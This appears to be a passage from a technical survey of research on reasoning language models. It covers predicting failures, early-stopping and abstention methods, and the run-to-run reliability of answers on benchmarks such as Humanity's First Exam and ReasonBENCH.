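### Predicting failure from the trace or the model's internal state

In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict wrong answers early enough to avoid a long and useless reasoning trace. They tested four open-weight reasoning models, mainly on competition mathematics. One method compares how often the model uses confident phrases, such as "no mistake", with how often it uses uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure". The other applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activations at the last token of the question, before any reasoning begins.

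On questions not used to build the methods, the phrases predicted success or failure with 86.2% accuracy and the activations with 97.8%. For gpt-oss-20b, the phrases were already a strong signal 2% of the way through the trace and became gradually less accurate as more text was included.

The 97.8% figure may partly reflect the choice of questions. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a classifier could do well by recognizing hard competition problems, without detecting anything about the model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their signals may partly track difficulty and leave open how far the signals capture a general limit of the model.

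When either method predicted failure, the software told the model to outline an approach instead of solving the problem. With the phrase method, gpt-oss-20b abstained on every question it would otherwise have got wrong and on none it would have got right. This would amount to 100% accuracy, but in another of the researchers' tests the same signal was only 85% accurate for this model. The lower figure is probably a better guide to new questions. Asking the model to check its own answer worked much worse, catching 46% of wrong answers and rejecting 57% of right ones.

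A system prompt that encouraged abstention had no effect on these problems, although a similar prompt had increased abstention on AbstentionBench. This difference is plausible because a prompt can get a model to look for missing information but can't specify which solvable problems the model will fail to solve.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal activations also contain information about whether a question has an answer, but that the models fail to abstain when it doesn't. A later test showed that a classifier using this information can fail when the questions change.

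### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Xie, Wang and colleagues ran that test in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (ICML 2026). They designed rules that stop a trace when it contains unusually many signs that a question is unanswerable. They chose the signs, 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine", by comparing traces on 400 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems.

The main rule checks the trace every 250 tokens and calculates its phrase density, which is the number of phrases so far divided by the number of tokens so far. A developer sets the stopping threshold by running the model on answerable questions and recording each trace's highest density at any check. With 99 such traces and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of these maximums. The rule stops a new trace if its density goes above the threshold.

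The guarantee assumes that the new question is answerable, like the 99 others, and comes from the same source. Its maximum is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of a false stop is at most 5%. Because the ranking uses each trace's maximum, this limit covers all the checks on a trace together, however many there are.

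This argument guarantees only a limit on how often the rule interrupts answerable questions. It does not ensure that the rule catches unanswerable ones, since a rule that never stopped anything would also meet the limit. It also does not ensure that the answers the rule lets through are correct. The limit is an average over all answerable questions, so the rule could stop half of the answerable questions on a rare topic and still meet it.

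Finally, the guarantee requires new questions to resemble those used to set the threshold, which Xie and colleagues say almost never holds exactly in practice. They therefore set the threshold on GSM8K and tested 12 models on four other sets of mathematics questions. The table compares their rule with one that stops any unusually long trace, and with no stopping rule. The figures are percentages:

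| Test set | Phrase rule: false stops | Phrase rule: unanswerable caught | Length rule: false stops | Length rule: unanswerable caught | No rule: model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5.4 | 70.9 | 4.5 | 32.2 | 6.8 |
| UMWP | 5.5 | 48.7 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| MiP | 3.2 | 73.4 | 20.7 | 61.5 | 1.1 |
| MMLU mathematics | 2.6 | 75.3 | 12.9 | 39.9 | 0.5 |

The phrase rule's false stops stayed near or below 5% even though the questions had changed, while the length rule was much less dependable. The phrase rule caught fewer unanswerable questions on UMWP because many traces there ended before the first check at 250 tokens. The low false-stop rates also help answer the question Fan and colleagues left open by showing that doubts in a trace distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, at least when software counts specific phrases.

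The classifier based on internal activations was less reliable than the phrase rule. With Qwen3-14B, it wrongly stopped 6.0% of answerable questions on GSM-MC, compared with 4.0% for the phrase rule, and 40.6% on MMLU mathematics, compared with 6.0%. The abstract of the conference version of *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* says that performance varies across domains and that the gains are especially large in mathematics.

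The phrase rule works without access to a model's weights, but it requires the full reasoning trace, so a customer who sees only a summary can't apply it as tested.

### Training models to abstain

Arora and colleagues tried to change the incentive by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, c for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, with c between 0 and 1. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds c, so this is the threshold rule on a different scale, with c in place of t.

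Standard reinforcement learning often failed with this reward. If a model solves 20% of its problems and an abstention earns 0.4, abstaining on everything earns more than attempting everything. Attempting only the problems it can solve would earn even more, but the model may never learn to do this. Once every sampled output for a problem is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and the model can't learn anything from that problem. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

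To avoid this, the researchers trained models to maximize

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_S is the probability of a right answer and p_E the probability of a wrong one. The slope of log p_S becomes very steep as p_S approaches zero, so even rare successes have a strong influence on training. They trained a single model for five values of c, each with its own instruction about how cautious to be.

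With the most cautious instruction, a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate on AIME fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. That is a large improvement, but the model still answered too often. The instruction corresponds to c = 0.8, where answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. The model was right on at most 17.8% of the problems, so at most two-thirds of the answers it gave were right. With the matching penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, it would have scored lower than a model that always abstained.

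The training used only mathematics problems, but its effect carried over to AbstentionBench. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. A standard Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve or worsen abstention, depending on whether the reward distinguishes an abstention from a mistake.

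## Trials of rules that stop reasoning early

An early-exit rule determines when to end a reasoning trace without access to the correct answer. Most such rules are designed to save tokens. Some are also designed to keep correct answers that the model would change to wrong ones if it kept reasoning.

### How an early-exit rule works

Nguyen and colleagues describe a generic algorithm that covers most of these rules. The model writes its trace as usual while software repeats these steps:

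1. It waits for a checkpoint, such as a paragraph break, the word "Wait" or every 64th token.
2. At the checkpoint, it computes a signal, such as the model's confidence in the answer it would give now.
3. It compares the signal with a threshold. If the signal falls short, the model continues reasoning.
4. If the signal passes, the software appends the end-of-thinking token and the model writes its final answer from the reasoning so far.

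If the signal never passes, the trace ends in the ordinary way.

Computing the stopping signal can also use tokens. Suppose a full trace has 5,000 tokens and a rule stops it at 3,000, an apparent saving of 40%. If the rule makes the model write a 32-token trial answer every 64 tokens, the 46 trial answers add 1,472 tokens and reduce the saving to 11%. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) reports that the papers that introduced two well-known rules left trial answers out of their token counts.

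These counts also assume that the software keeps the model's stored state, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole trace before each trial answer. Mo and colleagues cite a policy that saved 32% of tokens under this assumption but used 121% more when every check reprocessed the text.

To compare rules fairly, researchers often generate each full trace once and replay it to test every rule on the same reasoning. Replay works only for rules that don't change the text before the stop, so a model trained to stop earlier has to generate its own traces.

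### Three kinds of signal

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, make a model answer at each checkpoint and stop its reasoning once several consecutive answers agree. If the answers are 12, 15, 18, 18 and 18, a rule that requires three in a row stops at the fifth checkpoint and returns 18. The rule assumes that a model has finished solving the problem once its answer stays the same.

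DEER, which Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, measures the model's confidence in a single answer. At transition points, where the model is about to change direction, often with the word "Wait", it writes a trial answer. The software then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.81, the mean is about 0.90. With a threshold of 0.95, the software would discard this answer and let the model continue. In the theory's terms, DEER estimates the commitment, the chance that the current answer is correct, but not whether further reasoning would improve that answer.

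A third kind of rule applies a classifier to the model's internal activations, so it needs no trial answers once the classifier is in use. Liu and Wang also built one of these. They forced the model to answer at checkpoints throughout completed traces, and labelled each checkpoint by whether its answer and every later one matched the answer at the end. They then trained an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict these labels from the activations, without changing the reasoning model. The classifier takes little compute to run, but each new reasoning model needs a newly trained one because its activations are different.

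### Training the model to stop

Settle, the method that Brown and colleagues developed, uses the same labels but trains the reasoning model's own end-of-thinking token. At each checkpoint, let p be the probability that the model generates this token next, and let y be 1 if the answer is already stable and 0 if it will still change. Training minimizes the sum of

−w · y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

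over all checkpoints, plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions elsewhere in the trace. The first term raises the stopping probability where the answer is stable, and the second lowers it where the answer will change. A larger weight w produces shorter traces. The penalty turned out to be essential. Without it, the model repeated closing tags or gave no final answer, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0.03%.

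For Qwen3-4B, Brown and colleagues used 1,000 traces on 50 problems, and one training run took about 56 minutes on a single H100 processor. The labels don't depend on the answer key, so a wrong answer that never changes also counts as a reason to stop, which is sensible because continuing would not have corrected it. A model that followed the labels perfectly would return the same answers as the full traces, only sooner. Settle therefore targets verbose overthinking, and any gain in accuracy would be a side effect.

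Training on shortened traces works less well than Settle. When Brown and colleagues cut the same traces at the first stable answer and trained the model to imitate them, it scored 87.5% on MATH-500. Settle scored 93.6% with almost the same number of tokens, about 2,350 per response. Imitation teaches the model one stopping point per trace, along with the trace's particular wording, whereas Settle trains a separate decision at every checkpoint.

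To reduce harmful overthinking, Lee and colleagues used the segment-level method DASH to train Nemotron not to move away from correct answers. DASH finds each answer in a trace, such as "the answer is 12", and compares it with the answer key. Suppose a trace contains the answer 7, then the correct answer 12, then 15, and ends there. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalizes the whole trace because its final answer is wrong. DASH rewards the segment between 7 and 12 and penalizes the one between 12 and 15, with a penalty that grows towards the segment's end. Repeated confirmations of a correct answer receive progressively smaller rewards, since rewarding them all equally would itself encourage overthinking.

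Adding DASH to a standard training method raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by 0.5, 1.5 and 4.1 points for three models. A simpler bonus for short correct traces gave the first model about the same average accuracy as standard training. With this bonus, the model scored 58.5% on AIME 2024, down from 60.5% before any of this training. Lee and colleagues describe DASH's traces as longer but more productive than those from standard training, so the method improves accuracy but doesn't save tokens.

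### Whether models already know when to stop

Huang and colleagues, who measured how early correct answers appear in traces, claim that reasoning models have an implicit ability to stop at the right time but that ordinary sampling hides it. Their alternative sampling method, SAGE, is meant to bring this ability out. They also train the model by reinforcement learning, using the chains that SAGE finds, so that it writes shorter traces under ordinary sampling.

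An experiment by Brown and colleagues bears on the simplest version of this claim, that the probability of the end-of-thinking token rises when the model is ready to answer. They compared checkpoints where the current answer was correct and stayed correct with checkpoints at the same number of tokens where it was wrong or later became wrong. The token was more probable at the first kind of checkpoint in 51% of comparisons for the original Qwen3-4B and 81% after training with Settle, where chance is 50%.

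The original model's stopping probability thus carried almost no information about whether its answer was ready, though that information may have been present elsewhere in the model. Settle needed only 50 problems to reach 81%, which is easier to explain if training mostly connected an existing internal signal to the stopping token. That would fit Huang and colleagues' claim, but the experiment can't rule out that training taught the model something new.

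### A search through 3,520 agreement rules

Mo and colleagues asked whether any rule that stops reasoning when successive answers agree is both accurate and efficient. They saved traces from Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model on three sets of competition problems (MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024), running each model three times on each set, for 18 runs in total. The rules differed in how many recent answers they examined (1 to 30), what share had to agree (60% to 100%), how often the software forced an answer, and how long a trace had to be before it could stop.

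The researchers set three standards in advance: saving at least 10% of tokens while losing at most 1 point of accuracy, at least 20% while losing at most 2 points, and at least 30% while losing at most 3.5 points. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations. They call the study preregistered because they fixed the protocol in their own repository, but they did not deposit it with an independent registry.

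On the problems reserved for choosing a rule, none of the 3,520 rules met any of the standards. Only 40 kept the loss within 1 point, and the best of these saved 0.2% of tokens. The most accurate rule that saved at least 10% lost 2.7 points. DEER met all three standards with suitable thresholds:

| DEER threshold | Accuracy lost (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.33 | 28.2% |
| 0.99 | 1.03 | 29.6% |
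| 0.97 | 2.75 | 31.9% |
| 0.95 | 5.87 | 34.8% |
| 0.90 | 11.43 | 42.6% |

According to a sentence in the paper's appendix, DEER also failed the strictest standard. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's own results, including the top row here.

The finding that no rule met the strictest standard is fragile, because the AIME set had only six problems in each combination. One extra wrong answer lowers that combination's accuracy by 16.7 points and the average over all 18 combinations by 0.93 points, nearly the full 1-point loss that the standard allows. On another set of problems, held back for the final test, 364 of the rules met the standard. If every problem counts equally, instead of every combination, the best rule within the 1-point limit saves 9.1% of tokens, just short of the required 10%.

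The comparison with DEER gives much stronger evidence. At a saving of 28%, the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 for DEER. DEER also met the strictest standard on two models not used to choose its thresholds, while no agreement rule did.

Unlike the agreement rules, DEER measures confidence and checks it at transition points. Mo and colleagues varied these two features separately and recorded the largest saving possible with a loss of at most 1 point. At the original checkpoints, agreement saved 0.2% and confidence saved 13.9%. At DEER's transition points, agreement saved 3.9% and confidence saved 28.3%. Most of DEER's advantage therefore comes from measuring confidence.

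Agreement between checks misleads because a model forced to answer early often gives a placeholder. On one problem whose answer is −24/25, the model answered 0 at 27 consecutive checks, over nearly half the trace, and later solved it correctly. Early answers also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt that requests them. When the researchers forced answers from identical text with two differently worded prompts, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace but only 16% in the last third.

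Requiring longer agreement removes some of these placeholders but also delays the stop. A rule that required 12 identical answers saved 32% of tokens. In 216 of its 2,045 stops, it returned an answer that the model would later have changed. In 155 of those cases, the returned answer was wrong and the full trace ended correctly. In 16, the rule kept a correct answer that the model would have replaced with a wrong one, and in the other 45 both answers were wrong. Some imbalance is unavoidable when over 90% of the full traces end correctly, but the 155 lost corrections still reduce accuracy.

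### Ten methods on five models

Mo and colleagues tested only mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues replayed ten methods on eight benchmarks that also covered science, programming and factual reliability. They retrained two classifiers, Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, and ran the methods that need no training with their default settings. PUMA, one of the ten, checks whether answers agree only after its detector finds that successive reasoning steps have become repetitive. The phrase rule is the one that Xie and colleagues designed for unanswerable questions. The table gives accuracy in mathematics and science, in percent:

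| Method | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-distilled Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 59.0 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 74.9 |
| No reasoning | 29.7 | 38.1 | 46.9 | 51.3 | 29.7 |
| Phrase rule | 59.0 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 84.1 | 74.9 |
| DEER | 57.3 | 77.3 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 71.5 |
| PUMA | 56.4 | 79.9 | 65.1 | 78.4 | 72.0 |
| Answer convergence | 57.7 | 74.1 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 70.5 |
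| Thought Calibration | 49.3 | 66.1 | 30.8 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| TERMINATOR | 30.2 | 45.0 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 28.6 |

The phrase rule matches the full traces because it behaves almost as if there were no rule. This is desirable on answerable questions, but it saves little. The other methods in the table lost accuracy on every model. For most of the ten methods, the most common failure was stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer.

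Nguyen and colleagues gave each method a combined score that accounts for all the tokens it uses. The score is the share of the possible accuracy gain that the method achieves, multiplied by its token efficiency relative to an oracle. Suppose a model scores 40% without reasoning and 90% with the oracle. A method that reaches 80% achieves 0.8 of the possible gain. If it uses twice as many tokens as the oracle, its score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

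For gpt-oss-20b in mathematics and science, the phrase rule scored 0.19 and DEER 0.38, although DEER's accuracy was 5 points lower. A higher score is therefore no reason to prefer a method when errors have serious consequences. In programming, the best scores were below 0.15 for four of the five models. The researchers did not test methods that compare complete answers in programming, because each trial answer would be an entire program of about 600 tokens.

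DEER's effect also varied greatly with the model and the task. These are the changes in accuracy compared with full traces, in points:

| Model | Maths and science | Programming | Factual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | −1.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −5.1 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −11.6 | −5.4 | −10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −8.1 | −8.5 | −5.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen3-8B | −3.4 | −1.7 | +2.5 |

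On the factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B had 46.5% accuracy with DEER, lower than the 52.4% it scored with no reasoning. The two increases show that an added rule can improve answers, but an operator could not have predicted from the data that those two models would improve.

These losses are much larger than the 0.33 points that Mo and colleagues found. They chose DEER's threshold by testing 14 values on questions with known answers, whereas Nguyen and colleagues kept the default. In the table of thresholds, lowering the threshold from 0.995 to 0.95 led to a loss of over 5 points. The two studies also used different models. An operator who wants the smaller loss would have to tune the threshold for each model, using questions with known answers that are similar to those users ask.

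### Reasoning after a forced stop

Appending the end-of-thinking token does not always end the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues searched the final answers for thinking tags and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". At early stopping points, nearly 50% of Qwen3.5-4B's answers and about 20% of Gemma's contained these tags or words. Almost none of gpt-oss-20b's answers did at any stopping point. The rate generally fell with later stops, but for Qwen3.5-4B it rose again near the end of the trace.

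These rates are approximate because a word such as "actually" can also appear in an ordinary explanation. When reasoning does continue after the stop, users see it mixed into the answer, and the rule saves less than it appears to. A correct answer may also depend partly on that later reasoning, in which case the rule stopped the trace too early.

Early stopping can also leave a correct answer with less support. Nguyen and colleagues had a DeepSeek model score how well each trace justified its final answer, from 10 to 100. For correct answers on TruthfulQA, traces shortened by DEER scored 10 to 27 points lower than full traces, depending on the model. With TERMINATOR, gpt-oss-20b's justification scores fell by 60 points on both TruthfulQA and GPQA Diamond.

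A shorter trace contains less justification, which may not matter to someone who needs only the answer. It matters more when a person will check the reasoning before acting on it. Even with full traces, 36% of low-scoring outputs lacked a sufficient derivation, compared with 39% for DEER and 72% for TERMINATOR.

### Two other tests of agreement rules

Zhou and colleagues tested stopping rules by replaying 110 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 80 from a 7-billion-parameter model, and added 48 tokens to the count for each forced answer. They tried 44 usable configurations on the smaller model and 21 on the larger, including fixed token limits and rules based on answer convergence and voting. None both improved accuracy and reduced token use.

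For the smaller model, stopping on agreement cut average use from 2,808 to 1,625 tokens but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. A rule that took a vote among the answers at successive checkpoints lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and used more tokens than the full traces, because forcing the answers took more tokens than the rule saved. Zhou and colleagues also built an alarm meant to detect when reasoning is making the answer worse. It saved 7% of tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

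The replays are good evidence against large gains from these rules, but the samples are too small to distinguish a rule that loses half a point from one that gains half a point. Among the rules that saved tokens on the smaller model, the most accurate lost 0.9 points, which is one trace out of 110.

Caldarella and colleagues report a more surprising result for models that answer questions about images. They stopped a trace once its answer had stayed the same for a set number of consecutive steps:

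| Rule | Accuracy | Average length (lines) | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Five unchanged answers | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Two unchanged answers | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

They conclude that stopping early reduces verbose overthinking but not harmful overthinking. However, the higher harm rates do not fit their definition. Under that definition, every trace that was ever correct either ends correctly or counts as harmful, so accuracy and the harm rate must add up to the share of traces that were ever correct, which is 76.6% for the full traces.

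Cutting a trace can remove correct answers but can't add any, so accuracy plus harm rate should not exceed 76.6% for the shortened traces. The sum is 82.7% when the rule requires five unchanged answers and 77.3% when it requires two. Given the reported accuracies, the harm rates could be at most 12.3% and 13.4%. Counting correct answers that appeared only after the cut would not explain the discrepancy, because the sum would then be exactly 76.6%.

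Caldarella and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the rate of harmful overthinking for shortened traces. They may have generated new traces or used a different set of questions. Until that is clear, the reported increase is not good evidence that early stopping makes harmful overthinking more common. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on how that rate is defined. The rules cut average trace length by 48% and 70% and lowered accuracy by 2.2 and 3.3 points, probably because some traces stopped at wrong answers that the models would have corrected.

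### Saved computation or better answers

The evidence supports early stopping mainly as a way to save computation. The small gains in accuracy that some trials report often depend on how the researchers score traces that hit the token cap. Brown and colleagues scored Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 both ways, with a cap of 16,384 tokens:

| Scoring of unfinished traces | Original model | Settle |
|---|---|---|
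| Counted as wrong | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| Forced to answer at the cap | 95.2% | 94.7% |

Settle appears to improve accuracy by half a point under the first scoring and reduce it by half a point under the second. It helps more traces finish in time, but forcing an answer at the cap would achieve the same without training. DEER's 94.8% in the same experiment also beats the original model only under the first scoring.

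Saving tokens doesn't always make a system faster. When Brown and colleagues ran 100 problems in batches of 32, the original model took 324 seconds, Settle took 302 and DEER took 521. DEER's interruptions for trial answers took more time than its shorter traces saved. With one problem at a time, Settle cut the median response time from 13.3 to 7.7 seconds.

The clearest advantage of trained stopping is that the trained model runs like any other, with no trial answers or extra software. Its accuracy lead over a well-tuned rule is small. When the researchers tuned DEER to use about as few tokens as Settle, Settle's accuracy was 0.9 points higher with 11% fewer tokens, and the 95% interval for the accuracy difference just includes zero. Settle's lead over the LSTM classifier was larger, at 3.9 points with 28% fewer tokens.

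A trained model can also stop at the wrong time on unfamiliar questions. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and tested it on other benchmarks without adjusting anything, forcing an answer from any trace that reached the cap:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Accuracy with Settle | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 94.5% | 43.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6% | 70.4% | 36.3% |
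| GPQA Diamond | 55.6% | 55.9% | 13.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 93.4% | 90.8% | 35.6% |
| Minerva (university-level science problems) | 48.2% | 44.5% | 49.1% |

The model used fewer tokens than the original on every benchmark, but its accuracy changes ranged from a gain of 3.8 points to a loss of 3.7. The largest loss was on Minerva, where it also saved the most tokens. The original model's figures come from a single run, so some of these differences may be noise.

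An operator can raise an external rule's threshold or switch the rule off when it performs badly on a new kind of question. Settle and DASH build the stopping behaviour into the model's weights, so changing it means retraining the model or going back to the original. DASH takes its labels from the answer key, so it can train a model to keep a correct answer that the original model would have abandoned. Settle can't do this, because its labels use the final answer in each trace as the target.

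## Measurements from asking the same question many times

Even a model that stops reasoning at the right time may answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Researchers measure this inconsistency by asking the same question many times. They need only the final answers, so they can test commercial models that hide their reasoning traces.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a benchmark of this kind on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions, some with images, that most people can answer easily. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

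The questions form 136 families, each with four closely related versions of one task. The main score, family pass^4, extends pass^k by requiring a model to succeed on every version as well as on repeated runs. Family pass@4 measures whether the model can succeed at least once.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single run, and all five reached 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the two family scores was much larger for weaker models. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass@4 was never below 98.5%, but family pass^4 was as low as 18.6%.

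To pass a family, a model seems to need all four versions right on all four runs, or 16 correct answers. One correct answer to each version is evidently not enough, because a model that gets 4% of answers wrong could then fail at most about 16% of families, yet the lowest of the top five failed 19.5%. If errors were spread evenly and at random, a model with 96% accuracy would pass 52% of families (0.96^16), and one with 98% accuracy would pass 72%. The actual scores are much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families.

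A model can fail a family even if its answers never vary between runs. For example, it might answer three versions correctly every time and the fourth wrongly every time. The gap between the two family scores therefore combines variation between runs with sensitivity to small changes in the task.

The perfect family pass@4 scores also call for some caution, because a single success can come from a lucky guess. If a model picks at random among three plausible counts of coffee mugs, one of them correct, it will be right at least once in four attempts about 80% of the time.

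### How the exam's questions were chosen

The researchers started from social-media posts showing AI models failing at simple tasks, then wrote new questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. The five models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The failure also had to look absurd for a model of that ability, a criterion the researchers call "Shock Value".

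This filter removed many of the easy questions that models reliably get right, so the exam can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The best model still fails on roughly one in thirteen families of easy questions, counting only families whose original question at least one model had already got wrong. Rojas describes the figure as a share of easy questions rather than of these families.

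The filter also let in some questions that are easy for every model. The five models together attempted each question 20 times. If each model had a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one attempt failed, which is enough for the question to pass the filter.

Google reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that frontier models have made significant progress on the exam over six months. Some of this apparent progress may come from the filter, which selected questions the older models had failed. Newer models don't necessarily share those weaknesses. Google also invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. If it adds them to the exam, scores could fall without any model getting worse.

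As LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) points out, this is not an independent evaluation, because Google DeepMind developed the exam and Google sells some of the tested models. Two OpenAI models finished ahead of Google's best, so the ranking shows no obvious favouritism, but the choice of tasks could still favour some models. The order at the top is also uncertain, because with 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points.

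### Text, images and reasoning effort

Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and that extra reasoning improved results far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic tasks. This is plausible, because a model that misreads an image can reason for a long time from the wrong facts. Misread images caused errors in the same way in experiments by Caldarella and colleagues.

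The overall score is therefore not a good estimate of a model's reliability for someone who plans to use it only for text. But the 73% is a share of all errors, not an error rate, so it depends on both how many questions require visual perception and how often models fail them.

The gains from extra reasoning also don't show that reasoning makes a model steadier at a given level of accuracy, because pass^k rises with accuracy, and rises much faster than accuracy when accuracy is already high. If the chance of a right answer on each question goes from 90% to 97%, pass^4 rises 23 points, from 66% to 89%.

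Other benchmarks also separate models more clearly when they require repeated success. *CausalDS* (2026) tested 12 models three times each on questions about cause and effect in data. The models differed much more in the share of tasks they passed on all three runs than in the share they passed at least once. On the more realistic of its two exams, the difference between a model's best and worst runs ranged from a few percent of its average score to a factor of two. Much of this variation came from a few tasks with numerical ranges as answers, and from models abstaining on some runs but not others.

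### Thirty runs of everything

Most published comparisons use far fewer runs than are needed to rank similar systems. In ReasonBENCH, Potamitis and colleagues repeated every test 30 times. They compared 12 models that answered directly and 10 ways of prompting one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The six tasks ranged from programming and scientific problems to writing sonnets.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs. The prompting strategy ReAct outscored another strategy, FoA, in 77%. A researcher who ran each strategy once would have ranked FoA higher almost a quarter of the time.

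These percentages can also be used to estimate how many runs a comparison needs. If scores follow a normal distribution, a win rate of 77% means that the difference between the two averages is about one standard deviation of a single run's score. With five runs of each strategy, the better one would have the higher average about 95% of the time. For the two models, two runs each would be enough to reach that level.

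The researchers measured instability with a quantity they call run noise, the variance of a system's standardized scores across repeated runs of the same benchmark. These are the results for six of the models, with average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Average score | Run noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 1.73 |
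| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.35 | 3.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.23 | 3.40 |

The models with higher scores were generally steadier. Run noise is useful for ranking systems, but it doesn't directly give the chance that a particular answer will change.

R1's last place is surprising given its ability. The software that extracts answers from model output may partly explain it. Potatmitis and colleagues found that such software can fail over harmless differences in format, and that improving it and the prompts raised the average scores of all ten prompting strategies.

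They also divided the total variation in scores among its sources. About three quarters was associated with factors they could identify, mainly the benchmark, the difficulty of each question, and which systems suited which questions. Whole runs going better or worse than usual accounted for only 0.6% of the variation among models and 1.2% among strategies.

Answers can change often even when those figures are small, because a gain on one question and a loss on another leave the run's total the same. Such changes fall into the unexplained remainder, which was 26.7% for models and 24.8% for strategies. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding-agent test gave overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, although 16 of the 32 test cases passed on some runs and failed on others.

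### Attempts to reduce the variation

Potatmitis and colleagues then changed one factor at a time to see whether repeated runs would become more alike:

| Change | Average score | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature (0.7 to 0) | little change | no change |
| Better prompts and answer extraction | improved | no change |
| Perfect scoring of intermediate steps | improved | decreased |
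| More reasoning effort | no reliable change | no change |

The third change applied only to strategies that search through many partial solutions and score each one. The researchers tested it on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A program can check partial solutions to this puzzle exactly, which is impossible for most real questions.

The test of reasoning effort covered three reasoning models, with ten runs at each setting. Token use rose steadily with effort, but the differences in score were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Humanity's First Exam reported large gains on text, but it used different tasks and models, and its score magnifies small gains in accuracy. Neither result shows whether more effort makes models more reliable in general.

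Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more, so Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that random sampling is not the main cause of the variation.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the effects of different causes of variation don't simply add up. Any one cause can make two traces diverge. If a rounding difference does so at temperature 0, the final answers may vary as widely as if sampling had caused the divergence. Removing sampling might therefore leave the variation unchanged, even if sampling caused most traces to diverge at temperature 0.7. The experiment does show that setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably prevent variation.

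### Bias, variance and incoherence

A model can fail by repeating one mistake or by making different mistakes on different runs. Statisticians separate these with the bias-variance decomposition. Let X be a model's numerical answer, which varies between runs, let μ be its average, and let y be the right answer. The average squared error is then

E[(X − y)²] = (μ − y)² + E[(X − μ)²].

The first term, the squared bias, measures how far the average answer is from the truth, and the second, the variance, measures how much the answers scatter around their average. We can derive the formula by writing X − y as (X − μ) + (μ − y), squaring it and taking the average. The cross term disappears because X − μ averages zero.

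Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always answers 12, and another answers 8 on half of its runs and 12 on the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, which is all bias for the first model and all variance for the second.

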